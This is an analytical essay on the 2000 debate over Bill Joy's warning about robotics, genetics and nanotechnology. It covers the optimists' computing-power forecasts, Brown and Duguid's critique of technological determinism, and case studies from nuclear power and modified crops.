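# Social and software-based replies to the technological doom forecasts of 2000

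## What Bill Joy and the optimists of 2000 both predicted

Around the year 2000, several prominent American technologists predicted that computers would match human intelligence within a few decades and then pass it. Most of them welcomed the prospect, but one of them, Bill Joy, warned that robotics and two other new technologies could wipe out humanity. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000, he urged scientists to give up some of the research that led there. The essay started a long argument, much of it from critics who disagreed with both Joy and the optimists. Some thought both had left society out of their forecasts, and others thought both had failed to account for the poor state of software.

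Joy was hard to dismiss as a crank. He had co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. At Berkeley in the 1970s he wrote software that grew into a widely used version of the Unix operating system, and at Sun he helped design microprocessors and worked on the technology behind the programming language Java. He dated his worry to the autumn of 1998, when he heard Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, tell the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and he was struck that an inventor he respected considered them a near-term possibility.

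Joy took a good part of his pessimism from the optimists' books. Kurzweil gave him part of the forthcoming *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage describes people handing more and more decisions to machines because machines decide better, until switching them off would be ruinous. The passage turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy called Kaczynski's acts murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning. He found a similar argument in *Robot*, by Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market superior robots would squeeze people out, much as northern mammals had displaced South America's marsupials after a land bridge joined the continents.

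### Joy's argument

Joy's three technologies were genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics. He grouped them because they could produce organisms, devices or programs that self-replicate, or copy themselves without human help, which he thought earlier weapons could not do. One self-copying robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy had spent 25 years on computer networks, where runaway copying was already familiar. He considered it a nuisance there, since at worst it takes down a machine or a network, but in the physical world it could do far more damage.

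Joy's next premise was that a small group or a single person might be able to do the damage. Nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programs had tended to be large. Joy wrote of the new technologies, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He added that governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit and under competitive pressure, so no single authority could hold them back.

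Joy had different kinds of evidence for the three dangers. For genetics, he could point to a technology already in use, since the US Department of Agriculture had approved about 50 engineered crops for unlimited release. His own, narrower fear was that someone would design a plague. For nanotechnology, he relied on the engineer Eric Drexler, who had imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost any product cheaply. Drexler had also warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust in days, a scenario nicknamed "gray goo". Physicists had once persuaded Joy that nanotechnology might not work. Then, in the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made from single molecules were now practical, and Joy came to expect the breakthrough to assemblers within 20 years.

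The same news changed Joy's mind about robots. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, had observed that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at regular intervals. Here, Moore's law means the looser observation that computing power for a given cost doubles about every 18 months. Joy had expected this doubling to run into physical limits around 2010. With molecules in place of etched transistors, he expected it to continue for another 30 years, and concluded that by 2030 industry could probably build "machines, in quantity, a million times as powerful as the personal computers of today". Thirty years at one doubling every 18 months is 20 doublings, and 2^20 is 1,048,576.

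Joy wrote that this much computing power would be "sufficient to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec", which made an intelligent robot seem possible by 2030. Once such a robot exists, he wrote, it is "only a small step to a robot species", meaning a robot that can make evolved copies of itself.

Joy gave substantial support to only the first of this chain's three links, that computing power would keep growing. For the link from power to intelligence he relied on Kurzweil and Moravec, and he reported no advance in software that would support it. His own experience gave him reason for doubt. He had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, he found the ability to "think" plainly absent from the computers he built, and after 20 years he still could not make them as reliable as he wanted. He concluded that people overestimate their design abilities and so the robot future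 would probably go badly, though he could also have concluded that the robots might not arrive. For the "small step", he offered an analogy more than an argument, suggesting that the breakthrough to self-replication could come suddenly, as the cloning of a mammal had.

Joy considered other solutions before he settled on his own. Some people proposed colonizing space, but he asked who would be responsible for those left behind and doubted that humanity would leave its problems on Earth. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would act as a sort of immune system for the biosphere, and Joy replied that the shield could itself attack the biosphere. That left relinquishment, the proposal to give up research in certain dangerous fields. Joy said explicitly that this meant limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge, not just the sale of some products.

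Joy had a precedent in the United States' unilateral decision to abandon its biological weapons program, on the reasoning that such weapons take great effort to create but are easy for others to copy. The conventions of 1972 and 1993 extended the ban on biological and chemical weapons to other countries. Joy admitted that his own case was harder, because nuclear technology had split fairly cleanly into civilian and military uses and radioactivity is easy to measure, while genetics, nanotechnology and robotics do not divide that way. Enforcement would require inspecting commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. It would also need scientists willing to swear something like a Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle on colleagues.

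### The optimists' figures

The brain has about 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, and Kurzweil estimated that each connection performs 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. In an interview with Malone (1999), he said that a $1,000 computer would reach this figure by about 2019, and that machines with the full subtlety of human intelligence would follow by 2029 or 2030.

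The hardware date comes from a curve. For Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the raw material was the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines, beginning with those that processed the 1890 US census. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line. His points bent upward. Speed for a given cost had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the end of the century. The equation he fitted to them simplifies to

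log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11

where C is calculations per second for $1,000 and y is the year. For 2000 this gives about 2.5 billion. Set C to the brain's 2 × 10^16 and the year comes out at 2023, which is the date in Kurzweil's own list of milestones, although elsewhere in the same essay he says "around 2020". The forecast is not very sensitive to the upward bend, either. If the doubling time had stayed at the equation's value for 2000, about 1.2 years, the date would slip only to 2027 or 2028.

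Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, but his forecast did not depend on it. He counted chips as the fifth method of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Each time one method had leveled off, another had taken over, and he expected circuits built in three dimensions to be the sixth. Under what he called the law of accelerating returns, each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so progress speeds up. Joy similarly argued that molecular electronics would arrive in time to keep computing power growing exponentially.

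Kurzweil also said repeatedly that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and he expected the software to come from copying the brain. In Partisan Review's *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said the scenario he found most compelling was to scan the brain from the inside, in enough detail to show individual connections, and then build machines on the principles the scans revealed. He expected the scanners to improve exponentially too. When O'Keefe (2013) asked in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* how long a working artificial brain would take, Kurzweil answered that he had "consistently said 2029".

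Moravec reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Rise of the Robots*, he began with the retina because he knew from his own work on robot vision what it takes to do its job in software. The retina checks about a million small patches of the visual scene for edges or movement about ten times a second. Each check takes a program at least 100 instructions, which adds up to a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue, so it should need roughly 100 million MIPS. He then laid out four generations of general-purpose robot, each with the computing power of a more advanced animal than the last.

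| Generation | Comparable animal | Computing power | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, perhaps by 2010 | Lizard | 5,000 MIPS | Simple chores, with no ability to adapt |
| Second | Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | Learn slowly from built-in rewards and penalties |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million MIPS | Rehearse a task in simulation, and learn by imitation |
| Fourth, by 2040 | Human | 100 million MIPS | Reason abstractly and generalize |

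The plan also relied on commercial sales. Sales of factory vehicles that could find their own way would fund robot vacuum cleaners, and sales of those would fund machines with arms. Moravec acknowledged that there was far to go, since only about 10,000 mobile robots were at work worldwide and the companies that made them were struggling or defunct. He said he would be proved wrong if robots someday had enough computing power to match a whole brain but still lacked some animal or human skill. That would mean brains have an ability that computers lack, though he saw no sign of one.

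### Where they agreed, and where they did not

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's power is 200 times Moravec's, but at one doubling a year, that difference shifts the forecast by less than eight years. Even large errors about how much computing a mind requires therefore have little effect on the predicted date. The method offers no protection, however, if the missing ingredient is something other than computing. All three men judged personal computers to be about a million times too weak, extended a curve to close the gap, and expected intelligence to arrive within a decade or so of the hardware.

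In *Promise and Peril*, a reply to Joy, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often ended up defending Joy when other panelists called the dangers far-fetched, but he disagreed with Joy about how much research to give up. He argued that abandoning a field as broad as nanotechnology would deny treatments to the sick and drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would pursue it. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a professional rule against building devices that can replicate in a natural environment.

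Joy's disagreement with Moravec went deeper, and measuring computing power could not settle it, because Moravec accepted the outcome that Joy feared. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, granted that robots could displace people from existence "rather quickly" and was not much alarmed. He saw them as humanity's offspring and thought people should help them along and then bow out. Joy had already written that the robots would "in no sense be our children".

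Such forecasts can be accused of technological determinism, the belief that a technology's own logic determines its social outcomes. In the strong form of this belief, the technology fixes the outcome whatever people decide. In the weak form, it only makes some outcomes hard to avoid. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns comes close to the strong form. The critic Edward Rothstein observed in Partisan Review that, for Kurzweil, the speed of change did not depend on any particular invention. But when Zacks (2000), in *The Story of the 21st Century*, asked whether the advance of computing was inevitable, Kurzweil gave a reason that fits the weak form. He said smarter machines were "an economic imperative" and that people would have to repeal capitalism to stop them. Moravec called intelligent machines a "near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms, and he too pointed to the rewards that each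 step would bring its makers.

Joy is harder to classify. He wrote that humanity was entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", and he derived the dangers from what the technologies could do, saying very little about how people would come to adopt them. But he held at most the weak form, because he also wrote that it was not too late to change course, and he proposed relinquishment, which would be pointless if the strong form were true.

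Some contemporaries rejected all of these predictions. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, Raj Reddy, who founded the robotics institute where Moravec worked, said that none of the forecasts by Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true, because he did not see society spending billions of dollars on robots that exceed human abilities. Others made the case at greater length. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, argued that both pessimists and optimists were determinists because they ignored the institutions that slow technologies down and redirect them. Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist who coined the term "virtual reality", disputed the link from hardware to intelligence. He argued that software was too "unwieldy" and "brittle", words that Kurzweil's *One Half of an Argument* (2001) quotes in reply, to produce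 a machine that could escape its makers' control.

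## April 2000: Brown and Duguid's charge of technological determinism

Brown and Duguid (2000) answered Joy in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* the month his essay came out. *The Industry Standard*, a magazine about the internet business, published the reply on April 13. The American Association for the Advancement of Science later printed it alongside Joy's essay in a yearbook, according to the Foresight Institute's *AAAS examines impacts of nanotechnology*. Brown and Duguid (2001) made the case again in *Don't Count Society Out*, at several times the length.

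It would be hard to accuse Brown and Duguid of not understanding technology. Brown was Xerox's chief scientist and directed its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where Duguid was a consultant. In the 1970s PARC's engineers had built the laser printer, the Ethernet network and the Alto, an early personal computer with windows and a mouse. Xerox made a great deal of money from the laser printer, but Apple and Microsoft profited far more than Xerox from the Alto's ideas, so people at PARC knew that a working invention can be a long way from a successful product. PARC also employed anthropologists. One of them, Julian Orr, followed Xerox copier technicians and found that they solved hard faults more by swapping stories than by following the manual. Brown and Duguid had drawn on his work since the early 1990s. They were also close to two of the technologies that frightened Joy. Eric Drexler and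 his colleague Ralph Merkle had worked with them at PARC on simulations of molecular machines, and other researchers there were building robots that could change shape.

### The same reasoning in two moods

*Wired* had promoted digital technology for most of a decade, and Brown and Duguid thought it significant that the magazine had now published a warning. In their view, though, only the mood had changed, because optimists and pessimists both predicted what would happen to society by reasoning from the technology. Brown and Duguid called this reasoning technological determinism. If Brown and Duguid were right, Joy and Kurzweil had made the same mistake, and showing that one of them was wrong would not support the other.

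Brown and Duguid called the mistake tunnel vision: the forecaster sees the technology clearly but nothing around it. Joy saw a juggernaut with no controls, and they replied that he had overlooked the controls exerted by governments, courts, markets, professions and protest movements. Engineers can have tunnel vision too, and design products that look simple on paper but are hard to use. The PalmPilot organizer and Nintendo's Game Boy had beaten more complicated rivals because they were easy to use, and once enough people owned one, a confused user could find somebody to ask.

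Another symptom was "endism", the habit of announcing that a new technology will destroy something old, such as the book, the city, the company or the nation-state. Brown and Duguid called Joy's fear of a future that doesn't need us the ultimate example. Their book *The Social Life of Information* (2000) had already quoted a forecast by the computer scientists Gordon Bell and Jim Gray that all information about physical objects, including people, would be online by 2047, which Bell and Gray called "both desirable and inevitable". Brown and Duguid answered endist claims by pointing out that the book, the city and the nation-state were all still thriving. They had also listed the newspaper among the things that futurists expected to disappear. That forecast has proved more accurate, since printed newspapers in the United States have lost most of their circulation since 2000.

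Brown and Duguid joked that futurists wore "6-D lenses", after six words that kept turning up in their forecasts: demassification, decentralization, disintermediation, despacialization, disaggregation and demarketization. Each word describes something that was happening. The error is to follow one trend to its end and ignore the forces opposing it. Some companies were getting smaller, for example, which could suggest that companies would dissolve into markets of individual entrepreneurs, but others were merging into giants. The people who built communication technology crowded into Silicon Valley, even though cheap communication was supposed to have made distance irrelevant.

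Brown and Duguid's most direct objection to Joy's argument was that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million": once someone has taken the first step, they treat all the later ones as trivial. Joy had jumped this way from genetic engineering to a plague, from simulations of tiny machines to machines out of control, and from a peptide that copies itself to a robot species. In 2001 Brown and Duguid conceded that explosive growth does happen in computing, but they thought forecasters rarely predicted where. Few people had foreseen how fast the World Wide Web would grow after the Mosaic browser appeared, while forecasters had been saying for years that computers would soon understand ordinary language. That second example now counts against Brown and Duguid, since computers have become much better at handling ordinary language.

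Brown and Duguid proposed co-evolution instead of determinism, meaning that technology and society keep changing each other. The printing press and the railroad changed society profoundly, but governments, courts and markets also redirected them. They admitted that the word "co-evolution" was tricky. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, used it too, but he had come to think that technology was "erupting" while society fell behind. Brown and Duguid objected that this view gives technology a logic of its own, independent of society. Their objection seems too quick, because legislatures may simply work more slowly than companies, whatever drives the companies, and Joy's worry was largely about speed.

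They also thought that much of the restraint on technology would have to come from new institutions, and took their model from the political scientist Robert Putnam, whose *Bowling Alone* came out in 2000. In the late nineteenth century the United States had absorbed new technologies and mass migration at the same time, its cities were overcrowded and corrupt, and old social ties had weakened. Americans responded with a wave of new laws and organizations, including antitrust legislation, the American Red Cross, the Sierra Club, the NAACP and the League of Women Voters. The example suggests that a society can respond this way, but not necessarily quickly. Brown and Duguid put the wave in the early years of the twentieth century, but the Red Cross dates from 1881 and the League of Women Voters from 1920. That span of 39 years is longer than the 30 years Joy allowed before intelligent robots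 might arrive.

Brown and Duguid did not want people to ignore Joy. They described earlier alarms as self-unfulfilling prophecies, warnings that turn out false because people heed them. Their examples in 2000 were the economist Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply, and H. G. Wells, who expected technology to outrun society. The next year they added J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb and then warned about it. They hoped society would prove Joy wrong in the same way, and that he would deserve some of the credit.

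### Household reactors and power stations

Brown and Duguid's main historical example is nuclear power. They recount that in July 1940 the Caltech physicist R. M. Langer told readers of *Collier's* magazine that uranium would soon heat and light their homes and that a reactor the size of a typewriter would power their cars. Many people came to share his belief that nuclear power would do away with social classes, cities and nations. JF Ptak Science Books (2015), a bookseller's blog, adds that he thought the fuel would be too cheap to charge for. Langer granted that nobody had worked any of this out, but he called the remaining problems "difficulties of detail". The first nuclear reactor began running in December 1942.

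Langer's forecast is a good example of counting from three to a million but a weaker example of leaving out society, because his car would have failed even without protesters or regulators. A reactor powerful enough to drive a car needs tons of shielding to protect its occupants. Oppenheimer, a colleague of Langer's at Caltech, dismissed nuclear cars and airplanes in 1945.

Large power stations are a better test because the engineering worked. Brown and Duguid wrote that experts in 1974 had predicted some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, and that the United States ended up with about 100. The gap was probably smaller. They cite no source for the 4,000, which looks like a forecast for the whole world. In *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, Goodman and Krymm report a December 1974 forecast by the US Atomic Energy Commission with a top figure of 1,400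 gigawatts for the United States and 3,950 for the world, and a large reactor produces about one gigawatt. Bodansky (2004), in *Nuclear Power Development*, gives an earlier American forecast and the actual figures.

| Forecast | Area | Forecast for 2000 (gigawatts) | Actual in 2000 (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1972 | United States | 1,200 | 98 |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1974 | United States | 850 to 1,400 | 98 |
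| Atomic Energy Commission, 1974 | World | 2,450 to 3,950 | 350 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1974 | World | 3,600 | 350 |

The forecasts were therefore still too high by a factor of about ten, though not by the factor of forty that Brown and Duguid's figures imply.

In 2000 Brown and Duguid credited environmentalists, protesters, concerned scientists, the neighbors of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, regulators and treaties with curbing nuclear power. The dates suggest looking first at economic causes. American utilities ordered 129 reactors from 1971 to 1974, only 13 in the next four years, and none after that. Orders had dried up before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and long before Chernobyl in 1986. Bodansky emphasizes the demand for electricity, which had grown by more than 7 percent a year for two decades. It fell slightly in 1974, after the oil embargo,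 and then grew at less than half the old rate. Utilities found that they had planned too many power stations, and reactors were especially expensive and slow to build. By the end of September 1974 they had put off 70 reactors and canceled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. They eventually canceled 124 of the 259 they had ordered.

Public opposition and rising construction costs also played a part. At Shoreham, on Long Island, local and state opposition kept a finished reactor from running at full power. The longer version of Brown and Duguid's argument covers these causes, because they added "fiscal constraints" to the list and counted markets among the social systems that shape technology. But the relative importance of the causes matters, because a dangerous technology that made money would still have faced protesters and regulators,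 but utilities would have had much less reason to cancel it.

The forecasters of 1974 had good reason to expect the oil crisis to help nuclear power. Goodman and Krymm put the fuel cost of nuclear electricity at no more than 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 1.6 cents for oil. They wrote that, on economics alone, almost every new station for continuous supply in a large grid might be nuclear from 1980 on. They also discussed financing, licensing, safety and public attitudes, and said that several of these could not yet be quantified, but still offered 3,600 gigawatts as their reference case. So knowing about the social forces did not give them a good forecast. Brown and Duguid admitted that social forecasting is much harder than extrapolating a technology, and although they gave good reasons to distrust such extrapolations, they offered no method for making better forecasts.

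France provides stronger evidence for co-evolution than anything in Brown and Duguid's own account. It started from an American reactor design, and from 1986 into the 2000s it got more than 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power every year. Bodansky lists some of the reasons people have given: France had little coal or oil, one utility ran the reactors and one company built them, and opponents had fewer courts and local governments to turn to than they did in the United States. If the technology determines the outcome, it is hard to explain why similar reactors fared so differently in the two countries. But the comparison does little to ease Joy's concern, because a restraint that works in one country and not in another may be of little use against something that can copy itself and spread.

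### The self-employment test

Brown and Duguid also checked a more recent prediction against official figures. For years futurists had said that technology would free people from the office to work for themselves in "electronic cottages". The internet should have sped this up by making it cheaper for people working separately to find each other and do business. But according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of self-employed Americans outside farming fell between 1994 and 1999, the first five-year period since 1960 in which it had done so. Brown and Duguid concluded that people were leaving self-employment to join organizations.

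The figures count against the prediction that the change would come quickly, but they don't isolate the internet's effect. The late 1990s were boom years, and the Economic Policy Institute observed that part-time work and self-employment had shrunk as jobs became easier to get. That suggests many people had been working for themselves because they could not find a job. If so, the boom could have hidden an increase in self-employment caused by the internet.

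The result also depends on who is counted. The Congressional Research Service's *Self-Employment as a Contributor to Job Growth* reports that a government household survey found about 9.3 million self-employed people in 2003, under 7 percent of workers outside farming. New Geography's *Toward a Self Employed Nation?* uses a broader count of proprietors, many of whom also have a wage job, which grew by an average of 1.28 million a year from 2000 to 2007. Neither count is evidence that the company was about to disappear. Still, five years is a short time in which to test a prediction about how a whole society will organize its work. It is also an odd test for Brown and Duguid to rely on, since they believed that inventions rarely come into ordinary use in a simple or predictable way.

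### Bicycles and power grids

The idea that society shapes technology was not new, and Brown and Duguid acknowledged this in a note referring readers to *The Social Construction of Technological Systems*, a 1987 collection edited by Wiebe Bijker, Thomas Hughes and Trevor Pinch.

In the 1870s the fashionable bicycle had its pedals fixed directly to a huge front wheel. Each turn of the pedals turned the wheel once, so a bigger wheel meant more speed. Athletic young men saw the machine as fast and daring, while women in long skirts and older men who feared falling from that height saw it as dangerous. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretive flexibility, meaning that different groups can disagree about what a machine is for and even whether it works.

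The air-filled tire helped end the disagreement. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who did not mind vibration, laughed at it until riders who used it began to win, and then accepted it as a way to go faster. Speed no longer required a giant wheel, so both groups could want the same low bicycle with a chain drive. Pinch and Bijker call this kind of settlement "closure". Someone forecasting from the machines alone in 1875 might have predicted that front wheels would keep growing until riders' legs could no longer reach the pedals.

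The bicycle shows why the best design can be hard to identify in advance, since people are still arguing about what it should be good at. The example is less helpful for thinking about danger. The political theorist Langdon Winner complained in 1993 that this kind of history focuses on the groups that have a say in a design and neglects people who have no say but live with the results. If Joy was right about the risks, almost everyone was in the second group.

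Hughes, a historian of electric power, thought society has the most influence over a technology when it is young. As a power grid grows, it acquires investors, trained engineers, university courses and customers with appliances, and the people involved have reasons to keep it developing in the same direction. He called this technological momentum. One of his cases is the German chemical company BASF, which had become expert in high-pressure chemistry by making ammonia. After the First World War, its plants and engineers didn't have enough to do, so it looked for other products they could make, and moved into methanol and then gasoline made from coal.

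Hughes's idea of momentum gives Joy some support. Joy used the word himself to explain why work on the atomic bomb continued after the defeat of Germany, the original reason for it. If Hughes was right, a technology is easiest to restrain early, and Joy was right to want quick action. But people know least about a technology's effects when it is new, and by the time they have proof of harm, the system may be too big to control. David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. Brown and Duguid advised developers to consult the public early, but this helps only if the public can tell by then what to object to.

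Even so, a system with plenty of momentum can stop. American nuclear power had large manufacturers, government backing and 129 new orders in four years, and then new orders almost stopped.

### Was Joy a determinist?

The charge fits Joy's forecast better than it fits his conclusions. A strict determinist would have seen no point in relinquishment.

Joy also took social forces into account. He wrote that "our habits, our desires, our economic system, and our competitive need to know" were driving the research, and he thought they all pushed the same way. Brown and Duguid agreed in principle that society can speed a technology up as well as slow it down, but most of their examples are of slowing down. Society also did much to push nuclear power forward. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) describes how the American government paid for much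 of the early reactor research and offered to lend companies their fuel because it wanted a civilian industry to exist.

Brown and Duguid were also unfair to Joy's remedy. They described it as principled individuals refusing to work on dangerous technologies, and they offered institutions as the alternative. But Joy had also called for new institutions, much as they did. Besides an oath for scientists, he wanted inspections and new protections for intellectual property, so that companies could open their laboratories without losing their secrets. He had also proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up the subject.

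The remaining disagreement is about what happens if nobody makes a special effort. Joy thought ordinary commercial life would carry humanity into disaster, while Brown and Duguid thought ordinary social life already diverts and slows technologies, which gives people time to do the harder work. The sound part of their criticism is that Joy's essay gives little attention to this everyday resistance. How much safety the resistance provides depends on the technology.

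### Would the same brakes work?

A nuclear power station is easy to slow down because it is expensive, takes years to build and stays in one place, where inspectors and protesters can find it. The American government also controlled the technology from the start. The Atomic Energy Commission had a monopoly on it until 1954, and Holl and colleagues explain that when Congress let private companies own reactors, it required them to get licenses and kept the nuclear fuel in government hands. Even with this sort of control, material went missing. Brown and Duguid mention in a note that a plant in Scotland had recently failed to account for nearly 375 pounds of uranium.

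Joy had already said that his three technologies would not need rare materials that governments could control. Cost, which did much to stop nuclear reactors, would also do little to slow technologies that Joy expected to keep getting cheaper.

The history of nuclear weapons also supports Joy. Brown and Duguid mostly discuss power stations, while Joy discusses bombs. Oppenheimer helped design a plan to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. A version of it went to the United Nations in 1946, but governments never adopted it. The arms race went ahead despite the warning and the proposed agency, and by 1955 both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs.

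The 1972 convention on biological weapons, Joy's favorite precedent, had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons program for most of the next two decades. Biological weapons are much closer than reactors to the technologies Joy feared, since the equipment has civilian uses and a laboratory is easy to hide. The treaty's failure to stop a government that wanted to cheat counts against both relinquishment and institutional brakes.

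Brown and Duguid replied that laboratories are not isolated. Scientists compete, collaborate and watch each other's work, which makes it hard to hide an accident or a plot. They wrote that people who cut themselves off, such as Kaczynski, could be a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole". But Joy's argument was that the new technologies would let such people threaten society as a whole, so Brown and Duguid were assuming the point in dispute.

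Brown and Duguid could have answered Joy better with what PARC had learned about copier repair. Technicians who had the manual still needed skills they could pick up only from one another. When Joy claimed that "knowledge alone" would be enough, he treated knowledge as something anyone can download, but much practical knowledge can't be downloaded. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that even nuclear weapons designers depend on unwritten skill, and that people could lose the ability to make the weapons if they stopped practicing. The need for such skill slows the spread of cheap technologies as well as expensive ones. That need can shrink, though, because companies make money by building tools that let less skilled people do the same job.

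### Heeded warnings and false alarms

If a predicted disaster never comes, the warning may have been a self-unfulfilling prophecy that people heeded, or the danger may never have existed. Brown and Duguid's use of Malthus shows how easy it is to confuse the two. In 2000 they presented him as someone whose alarm helped to prevent the future he predicted. By 2001 they presented him as someone whose forecast was wrong and gave the authorities an excuse to treat the poor harshly. The first reading suggests that people should act on the next alarm, and the second that they should be wary of it.

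If a society has been warned of a danger and would probably avert it, the absence of a disaster is almost no evidence about whether the danger was real. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a danger is real, and that a society that has been warned will avert a real danger nine times out of ten. If no disaster happens, the probability that the danger was real falls only to 0.45/0.95, or about 47 percent.

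Brown and Duguid concluded that society should act on such prophecies even though earlier ones had turned out wrong. In the same chapter, they warned that exaggerated threats can lead to repression and the loss of civil liberties. Both points are reasonable, but following both requires a way to judge how serious a threat is before it arrives, which Brown and Duguid did not offer.

Brown and Duguid did mention a case where such a judgment was possible. Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900, and Brown and Duguid cited this problem, known as Y2K, as trouble that collective action had prevented. Skeptics pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia had started repairs late and spent much less on them, yet had few serious failures. Others answered that these countries relied less on computers and benefited from repairs that software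 companies had made elsewhere. The argument was never fully settled, but there was some evidence, because a programmer could set a computer's clock forward and see whether an unrepaired program failed, a kind of test nobody could run on Joy's robot species.

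## 2000 to 2007: Objections on crops, nanotechnology, robots and self-replication

Brown and Duguid also objected to what Joy said about each of his three technologies. They thought he had overlooked the people who were already resisting genetic engineering and, in discussing nanotechnology, had treated a computer simulation as if it were nearly a product. They thought he had made both mistakes about robots. Over the next few years, a chemist and a philosopher added other objections.

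### Modified crops

Genetically modified food was Brown and Duguid's clearest example, because they had watched opposition to it grow. In April 2000 they wrote that barely a year earlier the big chemical and agricultural companies had seemed to face no obstacles. Since then, protesters in poor countries had attacked Cargill's patents, Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds, and consumers had begun boycotts. By 2001 they had added that European campaigners had put up legal and regulatory obstacles, protesters in India had attacked companies that sold modified seed, and some farmers had pulled up crops they feared nobody would buy.

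The most expensive case was StarLink, a corn that Aventis CropScience had modified to make a protein that kills insects. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency approved it for animal feed but not for human food, because it could not rule out that the protein would cause allergies. In September 2000 campaigners announced that a laboratory had found traces of StarLink in taco shells. Food companies recalled products, and Archer Daniels Midland, a grain processor, turned away carloads of corn that might contain it. According to Brown and Duguid, Aventis had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink and was spending hundreds of millions on the contamination.

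A loss that size gives any company a reason to ask what the public will accept. Brown and Duguid thought the industry had failed to ask, and quoted Will Carpenter, the former head of Monsanto's biotechnology strategy group, who blamed "arrogance and incompetence". They also noticed that the argument had widened from the safety of the food to include who should own genetic code, who would profit, and what would happen to wild species.

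But StarLink also shows that a regulator's limit can fail. The corn breached the limit within about two years, even though farmers grew it on less than 1 percent of American corn land, because pollen drifted into neighboring fields and grain handlers mixed the harvests. Campaigners discovered the problem only after people had eaten the corn. The Centers for Disease Control tested people who reported reactions and found no evidence that the protein had caused them, so the delay did no known harm, but a recall would be much less useful against something deadly.

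The sterile seeds are an awkward example too. Farmers objected to them because they would have had to buy new seed every year instead of saving some from the harvest. That is a good reason to object, but a plant with sterile seeds also cannot spread by seed. Joy's central fear was self-replication, and public pressure held back a technology that would have limited it.

Brown and Duguid concluded that accidents and deliberate misuse of genetic engineering were still threats, but probably not to humanity's existence. The crop example is not enough to support that conclusion. Seed companies need farmers, grain processors and shoppers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Joy feared an engineered plague, and someone who wants to spread a disease does not depend on customers.

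Brown and Duguid were also a little quick to accept that the industry had collapsed. They quoted Henry Miller of the Hoover Institution, a supporter of the technology, who had told the *New York Times* that food biotechnology was "dead". Miller was projecting two bad years into the future, the habit Brown and Duguid criticized in futurists. Farmers later planted far more modified crops than they had in 2000.

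### Simulated machines and real ones

Nanotechnology met no public resistance in 2000 because hardly anyone had heard of it. Brown and Duguid's objection was that it barely existed. They accepted that Merkle and Drexler's simulations at PARC had shown molecular machines to be possible in theory, and they called this a remarkable achievement. But nobody had explained in any detail how to get from a simulation to a working system, and Brown and Duguid thought useful systems were probably decades away.

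A simulation can show that a machine would hold together and run once built, but it may not show how to build it. Building an assembler is the hard part, because the obvious tool for the job is another assembler. Brown and Duguid's objection, however, was about timing. If assemblers were possible, Joy could reply that a danger several decades away was still worth preparing for.

Richard Smalley made a stronger claim, that assemblers of the kind Drexler described could never work. Smalley was a chemist at Rice University who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, hollow molecules made of 60 carbon atoms. He published his objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001.

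He began with arithmetic that shows why self-replication mattered so much to the idea. An ounce or so of material contains about 6 × 10^23 atoms, so a tiny robot placing a billion atoms every second would need 6 × 10^14 seconds, or about 19 million years, to make it. If the robot itself consisted of a billion atoms and could copy itself in a second, a minute of doubling would produce 2^60 robots, or about 10^18. Together they could make the same ounce in less than a thousandth of a second. The assembler is therefore useless for bulk manufacturing unless it can copy itself, in which case the result is either an industrial revolution or gray goo.

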